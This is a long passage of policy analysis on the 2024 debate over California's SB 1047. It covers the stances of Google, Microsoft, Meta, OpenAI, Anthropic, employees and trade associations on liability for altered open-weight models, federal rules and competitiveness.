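There is no clear record of Microsoft declaring itself neutral, either. The committee's list had no category for neutral organizations, so Microsoft would have been missing from it whether it was neutral or undecided. Organizations sometimes announce a change of position in public. At the same July 2 hearing, representatives of three unions told the committee that they were dropping their opposition to a Bay Area transit bill because its author had accepted amendments. Nobody made such an announcement for Microsoft about SB 1047.

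Microsoft had some contact with Wiener during the debate through its subsidiary GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software. GitHub held a town hall with him where defenders of open source criticized the bill. Hosting the event does not show whether Microsoft supported or opposed the bill.

Microsoft is best described as wanting substantial changes to the bill, and its view of the unamended bill is unknown. Without the text of its proposed amendments, nobody can tell whether it argued about California's competitiveness, America's competitiveness or competition with China, or whether it repeated its 2023 warnings about losing control of advanced AI.

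Knowing what the amendments were would be especially useful because Microsoft had asked for licensing in 2023. Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that his bill did not require a license or permission to train or release a model. "I said no to those ideas," he said. If Microsoft asked him to weaken even the testing requirement, it had moved far from its own proposal.

### The official record in June and July

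The Assembly privacy committee's June list has 19 opponents, plus two organizations that opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. Most of the 21 were trade associations, including groups for fuel retailers and land title companies. No developer of frontier models was among the 21 or among the supporters. This may have suited the large AI companies very well, since the trade associations could argue against the bill in Sacramento while the companies stayed off the list.

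Nobody spoke for Google or Microsoft at the Judiciary Committee's hearing on July 2. The opposition's two main witnesses were Stoica and Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce. Eleven other people registered opposition on behalf of organizations, one of them on the condition that Wiener did not amend the bill. Under the committee's rules, they could give only their name, organization and position, so a company would have gained little by sending someone. Still, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz registered opposition in its own name, and Google could have done the same.

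The companies' absence mattered when committee member Damon Connolly questioned the opposition. He asked whether it was worrying to rely on voluntary commitments when the possible harms were catastrophic, how anyone could be confident that companies would always keep those commitments, and whether the opponents had signed them. Stoica answered, though Google and Microsoft had signed the commitments and could have spoken from experience had they been there.

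He said that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks" with hypothetical tests. He wanted the state to pay for research into how models work, and he wanted researchers to develop and publish credible safety tests. He argued that developers would then take the tests voluntarily, because the public and their competitors would notice a bad score. The state could make testing compulsory later if companies refused.

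Stoica knew from Chatbot Arena, which Google and OpenAI had used to evaluate their models, that public rankings influence AI companies. But a company that wants to top a capability ranking has much less reason to publicize a test showing that its model can help someone make a weapon. Stoica was also less willing to acknowledge the danger than Google had been in Seoul, where it agreed to set limits for severe risks, so his testimony is a poor substitute for the answer Google would have given.

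Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Connolly that Meta and Microsoft had both disbanded their responsible AI teams, so the public should not count on companies to look after safety by themselves. His organization had published the extinction statement, and its political arm was one of the bill's sponsors. Hendrycks gave no details of what had happened at Microsoft, and a company can reorganize a team without giving up its work. But a voluntary promise is weaker if the company can quickly remove the staff responsible for keeping it.

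The Markup quoted Wiener telling lawmakers that "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years" or what pressure they will be under to make money. His argument did not depend on anyone's bad faith, because even if Google's and Microsoft's executives were sincere in 2024, their successors might believe something else.

### Whether the August amendments changed anything

The bill was already advancing easily by the time opposition from large companies became news. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* records 25 votes to advance it and none against across three Senate committees in April and May. Companies that opposed the bill then had to seek changes in the Assembly or persuade Newsom to veto it.

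In the August 15 amendments, Wiener dealt with several of the industry's complaints and removed the perjury penalty and the new regulator. Google's comment that California would be one of the least favorable places in the world came before these changes, so it is unclear whether the company thought the same of the bill that reached Newsom. There is also no sign that Microsoft got the changes it had asked for or said publicly whether it was satisfied.

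One amendment may have made the bill less attractive to companies as large as Google and Microsoft. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) explained that someone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an existing model would not count as its developer, and liability would stay with the company that built the original model. Wiener meant this to protect small open-source developers. On Axios' reading, the amendment relieved small companies by leaving responsibility with large ones, though the final wording was less clear than Axios suggested.

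In late August, Axios named OpenAI as a critic of the amended bill. That doesn't establish whether Google and Microsoft also objected to it or had come to accept it.

### What employees said

Some employees disagreed with their companies about the bill. On September 9, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign it, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI sent him a letter supporting it. Microsoft was not one of the five companies.

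The signers believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who used to work at Google Brain, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI.

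Employees know more than legislators about whether a company can carry out a safety test, so their view that testing was feasible deserves some weight. The number of signatures deserves less weight because it combines current and former staff of five companies, and the former staff no longer had a job to lose. It therefore doesn't show how common this view was at Google DeepMind, which employs thousands of people. People who care strongly about a bill are also the most likely to sign a letter about it.

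The signers did not necessarily contradict Google's claims, since someone could believe both that AI may soon help terrorists and that SB 1047 would make California an unattractive place to develop AI. But the signers thought the danger justified the bill, and said so at some professional risk, while Google warned lawmakers about the bill's drawbacks.

Google employees had already influenced the bill's whistleblower protections. In June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google called for better protection for people who warn the public about AI risks. They wrote that these risks included losing control of AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction", and that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Two weeks later, the Assembly privacy committee opened its analysis with their letter and recommended stronger whistleblower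 protections. The Markup reported that Wiener then expanded the protections.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the June letter, told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early version of an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, in violation of safety procedures. He believed SB 1047 would either have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

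He was probably too optimistic that the bill would have prevented the release. No model in 2022 was large enough for the bill's main duties to apply, so Microsoft's release would not have broken the law. The whistleblower protections also covered smaller models, however, and an employee who thought the release was dangerous enough could have reported it to the state. The example therefore supports the whistleblower protections, the part of the bill that Google and Microsoft said least about.

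## How Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic argued about open models, liability and federal rules

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly explained their positions on SB 1047 in more detail than Google or Microsoft did. Meta objected to being held liable for what others might do with its open-weight models. OpenAI wanted Congress to write the rules instead of California. Anthropic asked for a long list of changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom the bill was probably worth having.

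Meta wrote in June and Anthropic first wrote in July, both about versions of SB 1047 from before the August 15 amendments. OpenAI's letter and Anthropic's second letter, both from August 21, were about a version close to the final text.

### Meta's case for open models

Meta had more to lose from the bill's rules on altered copies than a company that keeps its models on its own servers, because Meta gives away the weights, or trained parameters, of its Llama models. The Markup reported that people had downloaded Llama more than 300 million times by August 2024.

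Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president and deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes his objections to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and to a requirement to meet "standards that don't exist". GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations* also quotes his complaint that the bill placed "disproportionate obligations on model developers".

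The argument about open models is that once someone has downloaded a model, Meta cannot monitor its use, fix its faults or take it back. If the law still made Meta responsible for some of the results, Meta would have a reason to stop releasing its best models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* and Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* both describe the worry that this would hurt startups that build on free models because they cannot afford to train their own.

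Wiener replied to Meta that the bill "doesn't cover startups" and "doesn't ban open sourcing". Both statements are true, but a startup could still lose access to a free model if the bill led Meta to close its models. A full answer has to address how likely that was, which depends on what the bill would have required.

Others shared Meta's concern. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or host open software and models, told Wiener that they supported responsible AI but that the bill needed work "so that it does not harm the open-source community". Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, called the bill "troubling" and feared that it would concentrate the technology in a few big companies. Bloomberg Law noted that her institute receives money from technology companies, including Google and IBM.

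Sherman complained that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety tests the bill called for, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. House Science Committee Democrats made a similar point in an August letter, calling AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". Meta had promised the White House in 2023 to test its new models for some of the same dangers, so it evidently thought some useful testing was possible. But a company can keep a promise to test without knowing what counts as a pass, and it would want to know that before the attorney general could sue it over the results.

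Meta conceded very little about risk. Sherman wrote that the company shared Wiener's goal of "the safe and responsible development of the most capable AI models", a goal someone could hold while believing that an AI catastrophe was impossible.

In the passages that reporters quoted, Meta discussed competitiveness in terms of California. Sherman wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" and discourage the small businesses that the state "has led the world in fostering". Google's remark about unfavorable jurisdictions was also at the state level, though Meta also said the bill would push companies out of the state.

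### Who would answer for an altered copy

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a covered model and then publishes the weights. A stranger downloads the model, fine-tunes it until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and uses it to attack a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. The stranger has committed a crime under existing law, but Meta's concern was whether the company would also have to pay.

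Under the final text of SB 1047, responsibility for a fine-tuned model depends partly on the scale of the fine-tuning. If an outside party spends more than $10 million and uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model, the result is a new covered model and that party is legally its developer. That party then has all the duties the bill places on developers, and the original company is not responsible for the new model as a derivative of its own.

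If the alteration was smaller, the stranger is not a developer. Such a person "has no obligations under the bill", according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which supporters of the bill circulated. The original company remains responsible, according to *Guide to SB 1047*, a detailed reading by the blogger thezvi, who also supported the bill.

An outsider who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model would not always have taken over responsibility for it, because the fine-tuning also had to reach a computing threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. At prices where 10^26 operations cost $100 million, reaching that threshold would have cost $30 million. If an outsider had spent only $15 million at those prices, the original company would still have been responsible.

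| What the stranger does | Who is responsible under the bill |
| --- | --- |
| Changes the model without fine-tuning it, for example by connecting it to new tools | Original company |
| Fine-tunes it for $10 million or less | Original company, as supporters read the bill; unclear on the literal wording |
| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, using fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations | Original company |
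| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Stranger |

The second row is unclear because the definition of a derivative, read literally, leaves out cheap fine-tuning. The company probably could not have relied on that omission, because the unaltered copy the stranger downloaded was also a derivative, and the company would have had to take reasonable care that the copy did not "materially enable" a critical harm. The company's tests would also have had to cover changes others might make after training, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The attorney general could have argued that the company was careless to release a model that was so easy to turn into a weapon. The company could have replied that the legislature deliberately left out cheap alterations, but the bill was vetoed, so no court had to decide.

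Even when responsibility stayed with the original company, it would not have been liable automatically. To win damages or a penalty over the attack, the attorney general would have had to show that:

- the harm was a critical harm, which $600 million of damage to a power grid would be if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
- the model contributed materially, with more than information that an ordinary person could have found elsewhere
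- the company's own creation, storage, use or release of the model caused or materially enabled the harm
- the company had broken one of its duties, most likely the duty of reasonable care

The supporters' summary explains that the third condition depends on whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer. If the attorney general had proved all of this, the civil penalty for a first violation would have been at most $20 million, a tenth of the training cost. But the attorney general could also have sought damages for the $600 million loss, and perhaps punitive damages.

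Much of the dispute about open models concerns the last condition. A careful company would know that strangers can remove a model's safeguards, so it would have to test a version without them. If that version gave an attacker little help, the company could publish the weights and would have a good defense if something went wrong. If that version was dangerous, the company would struggle to justify publishing the weights, because it could not recall them. It might still be able to offer the model through its own servers, where it could watch for misuse and block users.

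Sherman was right that the bill would have been harder on open-weight models than on closed ones. But the extra burden would have been heavy only for models that became dangerous once someone removed their safeguards, and the public has the most reason to want caution about releasing those models.

Other opponents made the liability sound much broader. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, wrote after the August amendments that developers would be liable for "any potential harm" from a model built on theirs, "even if they had no role in building that other model". The point about having no role is fair, but "any potential harm" leaves out the requirement of a critical harm and the standard of reasonable care.

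Carlos Gaitan, whose company makes weather forecasts with AI, worried that an arsonist might use one of his forecasts. "I would be liable for that," he said at a news conference, according to GovTech. He acknowledged that the bill did not yet cover his company but feared that it might as his models grew. Even then, he would have faced little risk of liability if the arsonist could have found a similar forecast elsewhere.

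Both sides of the SB 1047 debate compared AI developers to carmakers. Anjney Midha, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said the bill was like blaming manufacturers for "every accident caused by a driver who's modified their car", a comparison that leaves out whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, compared a harmful model to a car whose seat belts fail, which doesn't account for harm caused by someone else who modifies the model.

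### Lessig's defense of the bill

TIME reported that Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, had joined three prominent AI researchers on August 7 in calling the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (Lessig, 2024) responded to members of Congress, who had made much the same case for open models as Meta.

He argued first that a developer would be liable for someone's misuse of its model only if it had failed to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He asked which other American industry could sell a product that posed such a risk without regulation or liability. He accepted that open-source licenses can sensibly excuse programmers from paying for ordinary economic losses, but he saw no good reason to extend that protection to mass casualties. He also noted that software licenses do not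 override tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) anyway.

This describes the final text well, but Meta's problem remains. Courts would have judged reasonable care after a disaster, when the danger would look more obvious, and nobody had settled what careful testing of a frontier model involved. A company might therefore keep a safe model closed to avoid a dispute over whether it had taken reasonable care. Lessig could reply that companies already faced this uncertainty under existing negligence law. If so, the bill would have changed Meta's position less than either side suggested.

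Lessig also argued that the bill would make open models more useful to build on. He compared the ability to shut down a model to a circuit breaker in an electrical grid, which makes people more willing to use electrical products. A business that built its product on an unreasonably dangerous model might face a lawsuit itself, so it should prefer a model that someone could shut down.

Lessig's circuit breaker comparison works for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, but it works badly for open weights because, as he acknowledged, the shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people controlled. A startup running its own copy of Llama would have had no circuit breaker. It would have gained more from the testing before release, because it could not easily afford to check for itself whether the model might help someone attack a power grid.

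He overstated his case when he claimed that the bill would do nothing to "restrict access" to models. The bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk, which could have meant never publishing the weights of an open-weight model.

### OpenAI's case for federal rules

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill outright in a letter to Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports that OpenAI also sent the letter to the press, so Kwon presumably meant others to read it too.

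Kwon argued that the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks the bill addressed are matters of national security, and that the people best able to manage them work in federal bodies such as the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies. Few people have this expertise, and Kwon wrote that if states competed for them, each agency would have fewer experts and the country would be less well protected. He added that decisions about open and closed models are tied to export controls and investment rules, which are also federal.

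The argument has some merit. Much of what a government knows about biological weapons is secret, and a state attorney general would be poorly placed to judge whether a model adds to what an attacker could already do. But the point about scarce experts seems exaggerated. The bill's nine-member board would have needed one expert on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and one on AI safety. The state agency, the attorney general and the auditors would have needed experts too, but hardly enough to leave federal agencies without any.

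The bill also excused developers where its requirements strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and it would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted (overrode) it. A federal law of the kind OpenAI wanted could therefore have displaced California's.

Kwon warned of "a patchwork of state laws", a reasonable concern for a company that releases the same model in every state. But a single state law isn't a patchwork, and the federal alternative was then mostly voluntary. Kwon pointed to the White House commitments, President Biden's executive order on AI and several bills in Congress. By his description, the three bills that OpenAI had endorsed would support the AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and improve AI education. None of those aims would require a company to test a model before release. The executive order was also at risk because the Republican Party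 had promised in July to repeal it, as Wiener pointed out at the time, according to The Markup.

In his letter, Kwon supported federal regulation in general but did not say what a federal law should require of OpenAI. He did not mention licensing, which OpenAI's chief executive had asked Congress for in May 2023.

Wiener answered the same day in a press release, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. He said the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He agreed that Congress should ideally handle the issue, but said it had not done so and he doubted it would. He argued that by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its privacy law.

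He also rejected the idea that the bill would weaken national security, arguing that testing models for the ability to cause a catastrophe could only help. He cited the support of Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs. Their support makes it harder to claim that national security experts would naturally side with OpenAI, though it doesn't show that a state is the best regulator.

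Wiener was nearly right about the letter. Kwon named the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and the new board, but he objected to a state having these roles, not to what the bill required of developers. A federal law with the same duties would have met all his objections about who should regulate. But Wiener went further and said that OpenAI "appears to acknowledge" that the core duties were reasonable. OpenAI's silence about those duties does not establish this, because a company can leave out an objection when it has a more persuasive one.

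OpenAI conceded more in principle than Meta did. Kwon supported the bill's focus on safe development "first and foremost" and wrote about federal agencies managing "crises related to AI risks". He did not say how likely a catastrophe was, but his argument makes little sense unless AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. He used that danger as a reason for the federal government, rather than California, to set the rules.

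He also argued from competitiveness, saying that the bill would drive engineers out of California, that federal policy should protect "America's AI edge", and that a federal framework would help the country keep its advantage "against countries like China". Part of this argument was already common among the bill's critics. Lofgren had warned of "a pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness in AI" two weeks earlier, in the letter that House Science Committee Democrats published.

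Of the developers' letters whose text is known, OpenAI's fits the midpoint reading most closely, because Kwon treated catastrophic risk as real and also cited competition with a foreign rival. But he used that competition to argue for federal rules, not for fewer rules overall.

### Anthropic's request for liability after harm

Unlike OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic said what would change its mind. In a July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed. It would not support the existing text, and it made no promise if the legislature accepted only some of the changes.

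Anthropic's letter made the clearest concession of any developer's letter. Anthropic wrote that future AI systems might enable large cyberattacks or biological weapons, or might act destructively on their own, and that there was "a strong likelihood" of such capabilities in the near future. It added that regulation was needed because private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks.

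Anthropic's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or court orders before anything had gone wrong. The July version of the bill would have let the state sue a company for large sums if its safety protocol fell short of the required standard. Anthropic thought this was premature because nobody knew which precautions worked best, and a state agency with no experience building frontier models might easily require the wrong ones. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

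Anthropic instead proposed requiring every company that spent more than $100 million training a model to publish a safety protocol, while letting each company decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly check that companies published their protocols and told the truth about following them. If a weakness in a company's protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability "even if the catastrophe was partly precipitated by a downstream actor".

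Meta objected to this last part. Anthropic defended it by contrasting AI models with laptops. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, the courts would not blame the manufacturer, who had no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help, Anthropic argued, and so has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

The comparison is more convincing for closed models. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, so its developer is closer to the position of the laptop manufacturer. But the developer can test an altered version before deciding whether to publish the weights, which gives it a chance to prevent misuse that the laptop manufacturer doesn't have.

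Relying on liability after harm has an obvious weakness when the harm is mass death. Damages cannot undo a pandemic, and a company can lose no more than it owns, so the most it could pay may be much less than the harm it caused. Anthropic suggested that "honest skeptics" of catastrophic risk could decline to take precautions "at their own peril", but a catastrophe would also kill people outside the company. *Guide to SB 1047* describes the amended bill as the best light-touch version anyone would get, yet still calls it "rather scary" to save the serious fines until after a catastrophe.

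Wiener accepted many of the changes Anthropic had asked for, but not the whole plan:

| Anthropic's request in July | Outcome in the final text |
| --- | --- |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, though another agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove references to perjury | Granted |
| Remove rules on uniform prices for computing power and AI models | Granted |
| Let courts consider the quality of a company's protocol when they judge reasonable care | Granted |
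| Restrict enforcement before harm to missing or broken protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly granted; fines needed harm or imminent danger, but the attorney general could seek a court order over any violation |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly granted; $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations |
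| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | Refused; 72 hours |
| Limit whistleblower protections to false statements and broken protocols | Refused |
| Remove the open-ended category of critical harm | Refused |

On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the amended bill. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the bill as halfway between the original and the version the company had suggested. Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, but it believed that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, adding, "However, we are not certain of this."

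Amodei thought the bill's main benefit was that it would make companies adopt safety protocols and be honest about them. He wrote that some developers still had no such protocols and that nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about their test results. But he worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that auditors might lose sight of the bill's main safety requirements. He thought the remaining burdens were probably manageable if the state used its powers sensibly.

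Amodei also answered OpenAI's main argument, without naming the company. He agreed that national security might in theory be best left to the federal government, but he doubted that Congress would act in time, because he expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years. He thought California could use federal guidance in the meantime.

Anthropic appealed to American leadership in AI without naming a rival country. In July it said it was proud to contribute to "the United States' competitive edge in AI" and that its amendments would avoid harming American competitiveness. Amodei's August letter mentions California's economy but neither American leadership nor China. When Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, it again spoke of "maintaining America's AI leadership". Appeals to national competition could therefore accompany support for state safety rules.

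### Why Anthropic reached a different conclusion

Anthropic trained expensive frontier models in San Francisco and would have had to obey SB 1047. It judged that compliance was feasible, which is good evidence against claims that the bill would have made frontier development impractical, because a company has little reason to understate the burden of a law it would have to follow.

Anthropic's interests differed somewhat from its competitors', though. It already had a safety policy similar to the one the bill required and had built its reputation on safety, so a law that made less careful developers catch up might have helped it. Google and OpenAI had little ground to complain about this, because Anthropic listed both in its letters among the companies with similar frameworks. Writing a protocol would have required little more of them than of Anthropic.

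Anthropic also kept the weights of its models private, so its support is almost no evidence of whether the bill was fair to Meta. The bill's rules for cloud operators gave Google and Microsoft a different reason for concern. Anthropic had also asked Wiener to remove those rules, arguing that they duplicated federal ones. Google and Microsoft were also much richer than Anthropic, so they had more to lose in a lawsuit after a catastrophe.

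The companies' positions were closer in July than they appeared in late August. Anthropic refused to support the bill as it then stood and objected to several of the same features that other opponents did. Google's criticism of an early version is therefore weak evidence that it took catastrophic risk less seriously than Anthropic. Comparing how the two companies judged the amended bill would provide better evidence, but only Anthropic published its judgment.

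Microsoft's reported request for substantial amendments looks most like Anthropic's first letter, though only Anthropic is known to have said which changes would win its support.

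## What the trade associations said on the industry's behalf

Trade associations made much more of their case against SB 1047 publicly than Google or Microsoft did, and their wording changed over six months. In March 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and its allies warned that the bill would encourage AI developers to move to other states. By late August, they warned that other countries would dominate AI. They did not name China, and they continued to argue that AI safety was the federal government's job.

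These letters are some evidence of what Google thought, since it supported nearly all of the associations involved. They are weaker evidence of Microsoft's views because its known ties to the associations are much more limited.

### How CalChamber's wording changed

CalChamber represents business in general. According to its *2024 Guide to the California Chamber of Commerce* (2024), it had 13,000 member companies, more than two-thirds of them with 100 employees or fewer. Eight organizations, including CalChamber, signed the March letter, which CCIA posted online. Ten signed the May letter, which another signatory, the Software & Information Industry Association, posted (SIIA, 2024). In August the coalition sent the Assembly a short flyer, CalChamber's *Floor Alert*. In September, 14 organizations signed CalChamber's request for a veto.

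| Date and audience | Opening concession | Main objection | Competitiveness wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 26, Senate Judiciary Committee | "we share your goal" of safe and responsible AI | The federal government is already dealing with the issue | Developers would "move into other states" |
| May 8, Senate Appropriations Committee | Same words as March | Same as March | Investment would go to "other tech hubs both inside and outside the U.S." |
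| August 23, full Assembly | "We support safe and secure innovation" | The bill is "fundamentally flawed", and the country needs a national approach | The bill "opens the door for other countries to dominate the future of AI" |
| September 6, Governor Newsom | "regulatory efforts to promote AI safety are critical" | Unrealistic guarantees and liability for developers, followed by the federal argument | Repeats the May and August wording |

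The change from "other states" to "other countries" is the best evidence of a shift. If a developer moved from San Francisco to Texas, California would lose jobs and tax revenue, but the United States would not. By August, the coalition was describing a contest between nations and arguing that California would help the United States lose it by "weakening our competitive advantage". It added that the winners might not follow the rules that SB 1047 would impose on Californian developers.

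In its May letter, the coalition copied its March opening word for word but added that the bill's identity checks on cloud customers could have "catastrophic implications" for California's technology industry and "the US's leadership in cloud computing". It also warned that the state would lose future tax revenue. The Appropriations Committee considers what bills cost the state, so it was the obvious audience for this point, and the addition may reflect that audience more than any change of mind.

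The coalition had already raised a foreign threat in March, when it argued that the bill would stop businesses from building AI that could protect Californians from "dangerous models developed in territories beyond California's control". It presumably meant foreign countries. This was an argument about safety, because it treated foreign models as a danger to Californians and not yet as commercial rivals. In August the coalition kept that argument and added the one about other countries dominating AI.

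The coalition shifted its emphasis towards foreign competition but kept its argument for federal rules. The August flyer begins with the need for a national approach and then turns to "global threats". In the September letter, the coalition partly merges the two arguments by first asking for consistent national rules and then warning about other countries, all under the heading about global threats.

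The form and the timing probably explain some of the change. A flyer for legislators about to vote has to be blunter than a four-page letter to a committee. Wiener had also just removed the perjury penalty and the proposed Frontier Model Division, two of the coalition's specific complaints in March and May, so the coalition had to rely more on general ones. Several members of Congress had also criticized the bill by then, including Pelosi, whom the flyer quotes.

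The coalition also changed how it described the danger. In March and May, it complained that the bill failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". In August, it called chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks "speculative", and in September it told Newsom that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent". These statements don't contradict each other, since a risk can be real without being imminent. But the coalition was more willing to acknowledge AI's dangers when it was worried about other states than when it later worried about other countries. That fits poorly with the midpoint reading, which requires it to have acknowledged the dangers and worried about other countries at the same time.

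The coalition became more open to regulation, telling Newsom that it would support "doing something similar in California" the next year, through an executive order or a bill, perhaps based on the US AI Safety Institute's new standards. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that the issue needed federal solutions. But the offer gave Newsom an alternative to signing SB 1047, and it committed the coalition to little, since nobody had written the new bill.

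At least one signatory backed specific federal measures rather than only referring the issue to Washington. On September 25, four days before the veto, TechNet, an association of technology executives, called for a permanent AI Safety Institute and supported two federal AI bills. But a permanent institute would not by itself have required companies to follow its advice.

### Associations that wrote separately

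Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that calls itself center-left, went furthest in dismissing the danger. On March 11, Chamber of Progress (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 would make developers engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". It said these and other nightmare scenarios had "no basis in reality".

No AI developer went that far in any letter whose text is public. OpenAI and Anthropic both treated catastrophic risk as real. Google and Microsoft had promised to test their models for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, which suggests they took those dangers seriously. Microsoft had also asked Congress to prepare for AI that might escape human control.

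The group had softened its language by August 28, when it and seven other organizations asked Newsom for a veto. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) calls mass-casualty weapons a "theoretical" harm but damage to California's innovation economy "all too real". A theoretical harm might still happen, so this is a weaker claim than the one in March. But the damage to the economy was also a prediction, because the bill was not yet law.

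Chamber of Progress raised concerns about competition and California's economy. It argued in March that the bill favored existing models over new ones and would entrench the largest AI developers. Its concern for startups may have been sincere, but this was also a more appealing argument for a technology lobby to make than saying that large companies disliked the bill.

The US Chamber of Commerce was milder about risk and spoke more about the country as a whole. In its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), dated August 22, the Chamber granted that government regulation of AI had "an important and appropriate role" in reducing potential risks. It called the bill premature, said it would duplicate federal work, and feared it would "stifle positive U.S. advancements". It called AI foundational to America's economic growth, but did not mention an AI race or any other country.

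SIIA had signed CalChamber's letters in March and May, but its name is not on the September one. On August 30, it and the Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics companies, sent Newsom a separate request for a veto. They made the strongest national argument of any association, writing that the bill would "weaken U.S. national security" and direct users to "less safe foreign models". They also predicted that American companies that did not leave California "would struggle to maintain their edge internationally".

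The argument about foreign models is that if American developers released fewer adaptable models, people who wanted them would use foreign ones, which might have had less safety testing. This could happen, especially with open-weight models. But SB 1047 also applied to foreign developers of covered models when they did business in California, so they would not automatically have gained the market. The argument is strongest for a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights online and has no business in California that the attorney general could pursue.

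SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association also called AI safety "a critical issue for policymakers at all levels of government", so their letter fits the midpoint reading better than CalChamber's letters do. But they did not say that AI might cause a catastrophe, and they could have been thinking mainly of fraud or faulty products.

### Andreessen Horowitz and China

The most open appeal to national competition came from Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that managed investments in nearly 100 AI developers. In the first paragraph of an August 2 letter to Wiener, the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, said that the bill would "weaken the United States' position as the global leader in technology" (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

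The firm also named China as the rival, which none of the associations did. It wrote that foreign companies, "in particular Chinese companies", were rapidly catching up with the best American models, and cited a New York Times article from the week before. It argued that this was "the worst time to be introducing unproven and arbitrary burdens" because AI mattered so much to the country's growth and security. Later in the letter, it listed China among the places California might lose developers to.

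This was three weeks before CalChamber's flyer about other countries. Lofgren had also raised American competitiveness in early August, and Stoica had talked about Chinese models in July, so the timing does not show that CalChamber borrowed the idea. But opponents were already making most of the competitive argument used in 2025 by the summer of 2024.

Andreessen Horowitz conceded little in its letter. It called Wiener's wish to protect Californians "a laudable goal" and wrote about what should happen "to the extent AI regulation is warranted", which leaves open whether any was. It pointed out that creating weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes, and concluded that the bill's benefits to California were "essentially nil". But criminal laws punish the attacker, while SB 1047 was meant to make developers take precautions before an attack. The letter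 is a poor example of a midpoint between the rhetoric of 2023 and 2025 because it made the argument about competition without admitting catastrophic risk.

The firm's evidence that companies would leave California was mixed. It noted that the state ranked ninth for new technology businesses in 2023, that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs, and that companies such as Tesla and Apple had moved their headquarters or built large facilities elsewhere. All of this predated SB 1047. It may show that California was already a hard place to do business, but not how much difference one more law would make, particularly one covering only the most expensive AI models.

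Ramaswamy also disputed Wiener's claim that companies could not avoid the bill by moving. He wrote that the July text did not tie a developer's duties to doing business in California, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. A company that moved its laboratory to another state might therefore have escaped the duties that applied during training. It would have had more trouble arguing that California could not regulate the release of a model to Californians.

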